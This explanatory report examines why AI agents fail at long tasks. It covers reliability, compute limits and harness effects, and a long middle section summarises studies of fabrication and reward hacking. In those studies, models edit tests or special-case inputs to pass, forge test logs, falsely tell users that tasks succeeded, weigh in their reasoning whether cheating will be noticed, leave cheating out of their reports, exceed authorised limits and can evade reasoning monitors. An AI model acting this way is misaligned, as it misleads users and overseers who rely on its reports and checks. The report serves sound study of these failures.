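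That warning matters here because a steep trend on easily checked tasks can't show how fast judgement is improving on other tasks. If the half-life in real work doubles only every seven and a half months, it would take about three years, instead of 18 months, to make up Naam's 33-fold gap and reach the current benchmark level. The benchmark half-life would have grown even more by then, so the gap would be wider than it is now.

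Poor judgement could matter less if models make fewer mistakes, as they did on the chains. Strict completion rose from 27.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, to 55.8% with Opus 5.5, released in September. Over 20 requests, those rates imply that the failure rate per request fell from about 6.3% to 2.9%. If it kept halving every four months, it would reach one in 190 in about ten months, which is low enough to complete 90% of the chains. But two models from one company are too few to establish a trend, and users would probably respond by giving agents longer chains. Opus 5.5 also still misses most of its own mistakes. It was among the reviewers that accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and without a message it repaired only 30% of newly failing tests at the next request.

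## Fabricated solutions and what training has to do with them

Some agents describe tests they never ran, or write code that passes a check without doing the job, and sometimes their own reasoning shows that they knew they were doing this. Missing ability can't fully explain these cases, because an agent that can't find the mistakes in its work can still report honestly what it did. Many researchers suspect that the way companies train and score their models is partly responsible.

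### Four kinds of fabrication

A model may invent a fact, such as a date or the name of a software package. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) cites an experiment in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code and referred to more than 205,000 different packages that don't exist.

A model may also claim to have run code it never ran. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research lab Transluce in 2025, describes tests in which an OpenAI model had no means of running code. When a user asked for a random prime number, the model gave a long number that wasn't prime and said it had checked it with a program. When the user objected, the model said it had made a mistake copying the number from its computer. In other conversations, it said it had run code on a laptop.

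An agent may also fabricate a solution by reward hacking. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked models to write a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. One of the five tests expected 210 degrees instead of 212 for boiling water. GPT-5.6 Sol made an exception for that one temperature and told the user that it had preserved the tests' "calibration expectation".

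Finally, an agent may falsely report that it has fixed a problem someone pointed out. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without changing any existing code. The agent changed a configuration file, and the service failed to start. When the developer complained, the agent said it had undone the change and that a comparison showed no differences, but the change was still there. A complaint like this can't show whether the agent believed its own report.

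The case comes from a collection of 547 incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed among 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools. In 86 of them, an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 an agent forged evidence, such as a fake test log. Only one involved an invented package, perhaps because a program that needs a missing package usually stops at once. These counts don't measure how common each kind is, because people report only what they notice.

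### Checking the claim against the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim a success they haven't achieved. It used records of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents from eight model families. The agents could take actions such as changing bookings and sending refunds, and a program compared the final database with the correct one.

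The database was wrong in 1,730 conversations. In its last message, the agent claimed success in 36% of these failures and admitted that the job wasn't done in 44%. The rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for typical phrases, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with 91.5% of the labels. False claims made up about 6% of all conversations. If every agent that succeeded also said so, a customer who heard that the job was done would have been misled about 7% of the time.

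The share of failures that agents presented as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It also varied by setting, at 45% for airlines, 47% for shops and only 3% for a telephone company. In the telephone tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have reduced false claims. But Advani had only one such setting, with 15 false claims, so other differences could explain the gap.

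Advani found the same behaviour in a benchmark of everyday tasks such as sending payments and managing music, where agents finish by recording either "success" or "fail". Agents recorded "success" in 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result, even after he left out two agent designs that recorded success every time. False claims were more common on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). On the easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success took fewer steps than those that reported failure, which suggests that they stopped too early.

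An agent can give a correct answer without doing the work to reach it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that on 97 tasks, Claude Opus and Sonnet did this in about one run in eight, and OpenAI's GPT-Sol did so in half of its runs. Usually the agent delivered a value that matched the reference answer but appeared neither in the output of its code nor in anything it had read. Scoring only the answers would have counted such runs as successes. Human reviewers upheld all 49 verdicts against GPT-Sol.

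### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent earned its score. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes coding tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the *one-off* version, a single test requires a wrong answer, while in the *conflicting* version, two tests require different answers to the same question. The instructions give the specification priority, so any agent that passes must have violated it.

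GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the short, self-contained problems. Some models altered the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the tested input or tampered with how the program compared answers. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

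The wording of the request had a large effect on how often the models cheated. On the short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% of the time when told to stop and explain any faulty test. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strict wording. On the SWE-bench tasks, a strict instruction reduced GPT-5's cheating only from 66% to 54%, but adding a formal way to stop and call for a person reduced it to 9%. GPT-5 could therefore often recognise an impossible task, and it usually stopped instead of cheating when it had an accepted way to do so.

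Anthropic runs its own tests with impossible coding problems. All Things How gives the results for Claude Opus 4.7, and *Reward Hacking*, a summary of another system card (the report a company publishes about a new model), gives those for Claude Mythos Preview. Both compare them with Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Cheated, ordinary instructions | Cheated, told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
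| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Opus 4.7 was no less inclined to cheat than its predecessor, but it obeyed much better when told not to.

Newer Claude models cheated less on the short *ImpossibleBench* problems, with one exception. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 2.8% of the impossible tasks and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7%. Sonnet cheated only on the one-off tasks, passing 43% of them. It also solved 29 of 30 original problems with correct tests, so a lack of programming ability doesn't explain its cheating.

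Ozer and Nti wrote 20 much simpler tasks of the same type, such as recognising a palindrome. Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never cheated on these tasks in 240 combined attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3 in 69%, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 100%. Sonnet's rate was 43% on one set of one-off tasks and zero on another, so a cheating rate depends on the tasks and instructions as well as the model.

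### One model, three time horizons

Cheating can also make it impossible to measure a model's ability. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts exploiting a flaw in the test environment or using a method the task forbids as cheating. For example, Sol extracted information about hidden tests and found concealed source code that revealed the expected answer.

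METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave Sol a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

The way cheating is counted affects an agent's measured 50% horizon. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 57% (four out of seven) if they are left out. Its 50% horizon is therefore shorter than these tasks if cheats count as failures, and longer under the other two methods.

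Each method also assumes something about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheats as failures assumes the agent would never have succeeded. Leaving them out assumes it would have done as well as on other tasks of that length, which is too generous if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. Counting them as successes treats finding the loophole as equivalent to doing the work.

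METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. But that figure may understate what Sol could do if it couldn't cheat.

### What the companies disclosed in 2026

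OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that in coding work the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. The news site Forkast reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries for users often played down or left out methods the model had described as cheating in its reasoning.

Anthropic has tested whether its models warn about results they have reason to distrust. It gave them faulty data and code that mishandled the faults. Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported the resulting numbers without a warning.

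Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because, in internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). An agent that uses forbidden methods to reach its goal is also more likely to have something to leave out of its report, although exceeding its authority is different from lying about the result.

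### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, is the best-known account of how training leads models to fabricate answers. It starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

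Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than a blank, even a guess at someone's birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct.

Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. The expected score for guessing becomes

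p − c(1 − p),

which is greater than zero only if

p > c / (1 + c).

With a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. With a three-point penalty, the model has to be more than 75% sure, and with a nine-point penalty, more than 90% sure. A tester who wants answers only above a confidence level t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points.

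OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything and got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. If only correct answers count, the older model scores two points higher per hundred questions. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the older model scores −51 and the newer one −4.

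A penalty works only if the model's confidence is at least a rough guide to whether its answer is right. Models did little better than chance in Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, so their confidence may be a poor guide to whether code is correct. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong patch will submit it under any of these penalties. The calculation is also a better explanation of why a model would invent a birthday than of why an agent would forge a test log.

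### Why shortcuts pay

An agent that can't fix the online shop's crash is much like a student who doesn't know the answer. If its score depends only on the tests, it gets no credit for admitting it can't fix the crash, but it may pass with a patch that merely looks right.

Companies train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes behaviour like that in the better-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability s. A shortcut always passes unless the scorer detects it, which happens with probability d and costs c points. The expected score for the shortcut is

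(1 − d) − dc = 1 − d(1 + c),

so the shortcut pays more than honest work whenever

d < (1 − s) / (1 + c).

The table shows how often the scorer must detect shortcuts to make them unprofitable:

| Chance that honest work passes | No penalty | One-point penalty | Four-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | 18% |
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 20% |

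Harder tasks require better detection of cheating, so a check that is good enough for easy tasks can teach a model to cheat on difficult ones. Consistent with this, *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave 20 tasks to eight models and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve. Training and a lack of ability can therefore both contribute to cheating, because a model has more reason to take a shortcut when a task is difficult, and past rewards make the shortcut a habit.

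Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows at least occasionally. In a simplified picture, each round of training multiplies the odds that the model takes a shortcut by e^(ηΔ), where Δ is the shortcut's advantage in score and η is the learning rate. If ηΔ is 0.1 and the model takes the shortcut in 1% of attempts, it will take it in half of them after 46 rounds and in 99% after 92. If the model never finds the shortcut, the odds stay at zero. More capable models find more shortcuts, which may be why cheating has often increased with ability. *CheatBench* (2026), for instance, planted clues to the answers in its tasks and reported that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of them than newer agents did, and used fewer of those they found.

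A score based only on the code gives an agent no reason to describe its work honestly. If a language model reads the agent's report and assigns the score, the incentive may be worse. Advani had five models score failed conversations, then compared the scores for conversations with false claims of success to the scores for those with honest admissions of failure. In roughly 70–82% of these pairs, the model rated the honest conversation as more likely to have failed. An agent trained on those scores would learn to claim success. Advani's judges were older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and he doesn't claim that any company trains agents this way.

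Changes between model generations are some evidence that training matters. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, that all the models it compared appeared to pass. The share passed by reward hacking rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. It then fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Ability presumably didn't fall, so more capable models don't inevitably cheat more. But the runs may have differed in whether agents could access the project's history or the internet, where they can find official answers, as they did in the Northwestern study.

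Reinforcement learning on code can't be the whole explanation. The models Advani tested on everyday tasks, including GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-3, came out before companies used such training heavily, and they still claimed success in 67–89% of the failures with a recorded result. They may have learned to do this from ordinary text, where a description of a task usually ends with the task done, or from human raters who preferred a confident answer. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to trace a particular fabrication to a particular reward.

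### Whether the model knew

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence of what they had noticed. Ozer and Nti had two language models read the reasoning and final report of every cheating attempt, and counted a finding only if both agreed:

| Model | Cheating attempts | Reasoning recognised the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Recognised it but didn't disclose it |
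|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 0% |

The reasoning identified the conflict in 97% of the 467 attempts. In about a third it described the solution as a hack or cheating, and in about a third it discussed whether somebody would notice. Only 30% of the reports explained the conflict clearly. Many others mentioned the exception neutrally, without stating that it broke the specification.

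The original instructions contributed to the cheating. They told the agent to follow the specification, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When Ozer and Nti added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and the agents reported the conflict in 279. All seven models were therefore able to act honestly. An unclear request can excuse an agent for choosing the tests over the specification, but not for writing a report that hides the choice.

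A model's statements about cheating in general are less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose a shortcut in 200 hypothetical dilemmas and mostly gave moral reasons for refusing. Asking about a specific piece of work seems more useful. Ghosh asked the Claude models for a final report after 55 cheating runs, and every report mentioned the special case. Before being asked, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheating runs. They had mostly written no visible text, so they hadn't made a false statement, but the user still wouldn't have known about the special case.

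A model can admit in its reasoning that something is wrong with its solution and still be unable to produce a correct one. The palindrome tasks were easy, and the models left a correct solution in place once they knew it was acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol's longest tasks for METR were far harder. Sol may have known that it was breaking the rules and also been unable to finish the work any other way. Nobody can therefore choose confidently between the estimates of 11 hours and 71 hours.

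Other fabrications come with no such admission. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking didn't check the database before telling the customer that the requested action had worked. It had only reasoned that the action should have worked. OpenAI's o3 couldn't access its reasoning from earlier turns because the system discarded it. Transluce suggested that this might have led o3 to make up an explanation when a user asked how it had found a number.

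In these cases the model may not be hiding anything it knows, so training it to disclose what it has noticed would help little. It needs to check the facts, and it may fail to do so because it lacks the skill or because training never corrected a habit of not checking. A model can report every problem it notices and still deliver a lot of broken code. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a perfect score on Anthropic's test of reporting doubtful numbers but failed most of Cuadron and Gupta's chains.

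An admission in a model's written reasoning is stronger evidence than the lack of one, because the reasoning may leave out things that influenced the answer. For some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, OpenAI and Google also release only summaries of the reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured by the open discussion of misconduct in Sol's reasoning, and credited OpenAI with not training the model to make its reasoning look better. But METR warned that if later models appeared to misbehave much less, they might only have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also reported that models of Astra's class could evade the systems that monitor their reasoning, mainly in tests where they were told to try.

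## The view that failures come from too little compute

A model that has the necessary skills and doesn't cheat will still fail if it stops before reaching the answer. On this view, giving the same models more inference compute would eliminate many of today's failures.

At the online shop, one agent could work longer, tracing every use of the basket table and testing several theories about the crash. Several agents could each write a patch, or they could divide the work so that, for example, one tries to reproduce the crash, another reads the code and a third reviews the patch. Separate attempts help only if a person or program can tell which patch is right, and a reviewing agent is useful only if it can recognise a mistake.

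### Limits that cut agents off

Evaluators usually cap an agent's work at a set number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested agents with higher caps. Its *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its short cybersecurity exercises only when they had at least 10 million tokens. In a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model reached the end with fewer than 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

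Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks and compared it with t, the time a skilled person would need. It found roughly

tokens ∝ t^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.

When AISI raised the token budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million, the leading models' 80% time horizon grew from about two hours to about 14. The lower limit had hidden a lot of ability, as AISI had warned. But if tokens were the only thing stopping the agents, a budget 20 times as large would have let them complete tasks at least 20 times as long, not seven, so something else was probably stopping them on the longest tasks.

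Cybersecurity is a favorable case for this view, because an agent usually knows at once whether it has broken in. AISI expects extra compute to help less where agents can't check their work. On HealthBench, a test of medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual compute budget.

### Agents that stop with tokens to spare

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4, far more tokens than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from one million to 10 million tokens improved scores by about 12 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow up to about 16 million, nearly doubling the limit added only 0.3 points. The usual limit evidently isn't what holds agents back on these software repairs,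 although a much smaller one would have lowered their scores.

But the same experiment suggests that the agents often gave up too soon. Agents could keep working after submitting a repair and submit again. In one version, the software replied only that it had saved the answer and invited the agent to refine it or try a substantially different approach. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of runs that had produced a correct repair rose by 12.7 percentage points after the first submission. When the software also told the agent whether each repair was correct, the gain was 16 points, so most of the improvement came without feedback on correctness. Agents that reached a correct repair tended to keep it, so McFadyen and colleagues got the same result when they scored only the last submission.

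A higher token limit alone wouldn't have helped these agents, since they would have submitted the same repair at the same point. Somebody had to make them continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also does this, giving each agent 100 million tokens per problem and resuming its session if it exits early. The failures then have two causes, because the agent used too little compute and did so out of a habit of stopping early that its training had left in place.

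By contrast, merely restarting the agents didn't help in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. This may be because a restart, unlike an invitation to try something different, doesn't make an agent reconsider its work. The two groups also used different tasks, and McFadyen's models were mostly older, so such an invitation may help current models less.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* started a public dispute over whether models had failed or had merely run out of space to write their answers. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles that they could make steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller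 one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.

Beyond a certain puzzle size, the models' accuracy collapsed to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at about the same size even when they were given the complete method. Many readers took this as proof that such models don't really reason.

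Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author. He pointed out that the models had to write out every move. If a move takes about ten tokens, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the 4,095 moves needed for 12 disks, but not for the 8,191 needed for 13. He also noticed that the Apple researchers had counted failures against the models on some puzzles that had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, they wrote it correctly. He later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that some of its mathematics was wrong.

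Including impossible puzzles was a mistake, and the output limit explains the failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. But the limit doesn't explain failures at about ten disks, where the full list of moves would take only some 10,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed river crossings with three pairs, which take 11 moves. Writing a program that solves the puzzle isn't a fair substitute for listing the moves, because the program is in many textbooks and the original test was whether a model could carry out a long procedure without error.

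Later tests supported each side on a different puzzle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, which removed the output limit, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. But models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. A few months later, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They asked a small model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several of its answers.

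The million-step result is good evidence that compute can make up for unreliable execution. But Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and divided the task for it. Voting worked because the model was usually right about each small step. An engineer who asks for a repair can seldom divide the job into such steps.

### Eight attempts at the same chain

The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, subtracts from 1 the chance that all k attempts fail. With GPT-6 Astra's success rate of 53.2% on the 20-request chains, eight attempts should succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.468^8, or 99.8%. Cuadron and Gupta ran every agent eight times on each chain, so the prediction can be compared with what happened:

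| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts, predicted | Eight attempts, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | over 99.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 99.8% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 99.7% | 77.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 98.1% | 60.0% |

The prediction is wrong because it gives every chain the same chance of success. If an agent always completed some chains and never completed the others, eight attempts would do no better than one. Astra comes fairly close to that. It failed all eight attempts on about 36% of the chains and succeeded in 83% of its attempts on the rest (53.2/63.9). GLM-5.3-Flash completed slightly fewer chains than Astra on a single attempt, but it completed far more over eight because it is much less consistent.

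An agent with a 10% chance of solving a chain on each attempt would fail eight times in a row 43% of the time, so eight failures don't prove that Astra can't solve a chain. Still, running a few more attempts is a poor remedy for chains like these.

Faulty tests can't easily explain all of Astra's failures either. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 83.9% of the chains at least once, so on at least a fifth of all the chains, Opus succeeded and Astra never did. Opus may have remembered some of the code, since it can reproduce parts of these public projects almost word for word, but Cuadron and Gupta found no measurable advantage on the projects it had memorised.

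A token limit didn't cut Astra short either, because the agents could make unlimited calls to the model. Astra made the fewest calls of the ten models, with a median of 182 per chain. This isn't good evidence that it stopped too early, because Opus 5.5 did best with only 216, while GLM-5.3-Flash made 739. On the chains that only Opus completed, Astra therefore probably lacked some ability or repeated a habit in every attempt, such as trusting its own tests. The results don't show whether one much longer attempt with better feedback would have succeeded.

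### Picking out the right attempt

Producing a correct attempt and choosing it are separate steps, and Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured both:

chance of a correct submission = chance that some attempt is correct × chance of choosing it when there is one.

In one experiment, five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 competition problems, and each model then chose one of its own programs to submit. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55 (62.5% of the 88). It had solved 66 with a single attempt, so the extra compute produced more correct programs but lowered its score.

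On 27 of the 33 lost problems, the model never returned a usable choice and the software submitted nothing, so most of the loss had little to do with judgement. Keeping the first program in those cases would have raised the score to 78. Yang and colleagues also dropped the judge and ran each program on the example inputs and outputs printed with the problem. Choosing the program that passed the most examples would have solved 87.

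Mathematics problems come without such examples. Qwen3-Next found at least one correct answer on 38 of 60 mathematics problems but chose a correct one on only 30. It solved 31 in a single attempt. Without a load test, the engineer at the online shop is in a similar position.

More planning and review didn't help agents either. In one method, the model drafted several plans for a task in everyday apps, chose one and carried it out. This lowered the average success rate by more than four points, but some of the weaker models often failed to produce a plan in the required form, so the result is weak evidence about whether choosing among good plans helps. In another method, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its progress every two steps, and its score fell from 78 to 55 out of 160 tasks. Each system used the same model for every role, so a reviewer would probably miss the same mistakes as the agent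 it was reviewing.

### Searching for proofs

A program can check every attempt at a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so one success among many failures is enough. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of unsolved problems. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a benchmark of 68 that the mathematician Thomas Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty. No one had solved any of them by that August.

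*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Because of a mistake about prices, Astra's failed attempts ran to about $550 each. Astra also solved a third problem for $405, which was over the budget, and Epoch didn't count it.

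Epoch then let Astra try again, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Over all attempts it solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", and the last three rows support this. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and a $300 limit would have been too low to show that Astra could settle it. But as on the chains, the successes are concentrated in a few problems. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that the expected cost of a solution at the benchmark's budget is about $10,000. The actual cost over all attempts was more than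 $44,000 per problem solved.

Some of the failures may still be due to a lack of compute, because Astra had to find an argument and also translate it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved with an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Astra may have had the right idea for a problem and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

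Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. These included several that Astra had failed to solve two months earlier. Epoch doesn't list the solutions' cost, so it is unclear whether a better model or a bigger budget made the difference.

### What a success costs

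Solving a problem with AI is of little practical use if hiring a person would cost less. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

METR applied it to its experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's estimates, METR put human effort at about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. The AI models being tested had up to five days and $10,000 each, and METR prompted them to continue because they often declared the work finished without trying very hard.

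The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. At $3,300, a person working at METR's estimated rate would also have gained about 1.3%. The newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each doubling of the budget added only about the same gain.

Running an agent twice may not double the gain. METR compares the work to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the low branches, it soon picks them bare, leaving nothing for a second agent of the same kind. GPT-5.5, for instance, produced about 650 variants of the training program, most of which changed the same few settings.

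The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs them $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments. METR thinks its harness encouraged waste by giving agents constant access to 32 graphics processors, but doubts that cheaper runs would change the horizons much. The Decoder points out that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which might do considerably better.

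Giving a weaker model extra compute can also cost more than using a stronger model. In Yang and colleagues' mathematics test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 problems with three attempts and a judge, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt each, at 10.3 cents. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, when Flash would be cheaper than Opus, though still less accurate. In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems on its first attempt for 1.3 cents each, so further attempts could have solved at most one more.

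For ordinary tasks, the model's own bill is often small. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Someone may still have to check the result. If each attempt costs c, checking it costs v and the chance of success is p, the expected cost of one good result is

(c + v) / p.

Suppose a repair would take the shop's engineer two hours, or $300 at METR's rate. An attempt by the agent costs 3% of that, or $9, and half an hour of her time to check it costs $75, for a total of $84. If the agent succeeds half the time, a good repair costs $168 on average. If it succeeds 20% of the time, a good repair costs $420, which is more than if she wrote it herself. The agent saves money only if it succeeds more than 28% of the time. If the job is like the chains that Astra failed eight times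 out of eight, she will have spent $672 after eight attempts and will still have to make the repair.

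## The view that failures come from how models are set up and prompted

The shop's engineer could change the agent's setup instead of paying for a ninth attempt. She could give it a load test, let it read the server's settings, use a different harness, or write a better prompt. People who favour this explanation point out that a test score depends on the harness, the prompt and the available information as well as the model, so changing any of them might turn a failure into a success.

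### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A striking example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and gives no instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and how to win, then complete at least six levels. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed it, so a model that wins but takes too many actions loses points.

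In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, on games that it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
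| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, but luck can hardly explain a gap this large at all six settings.

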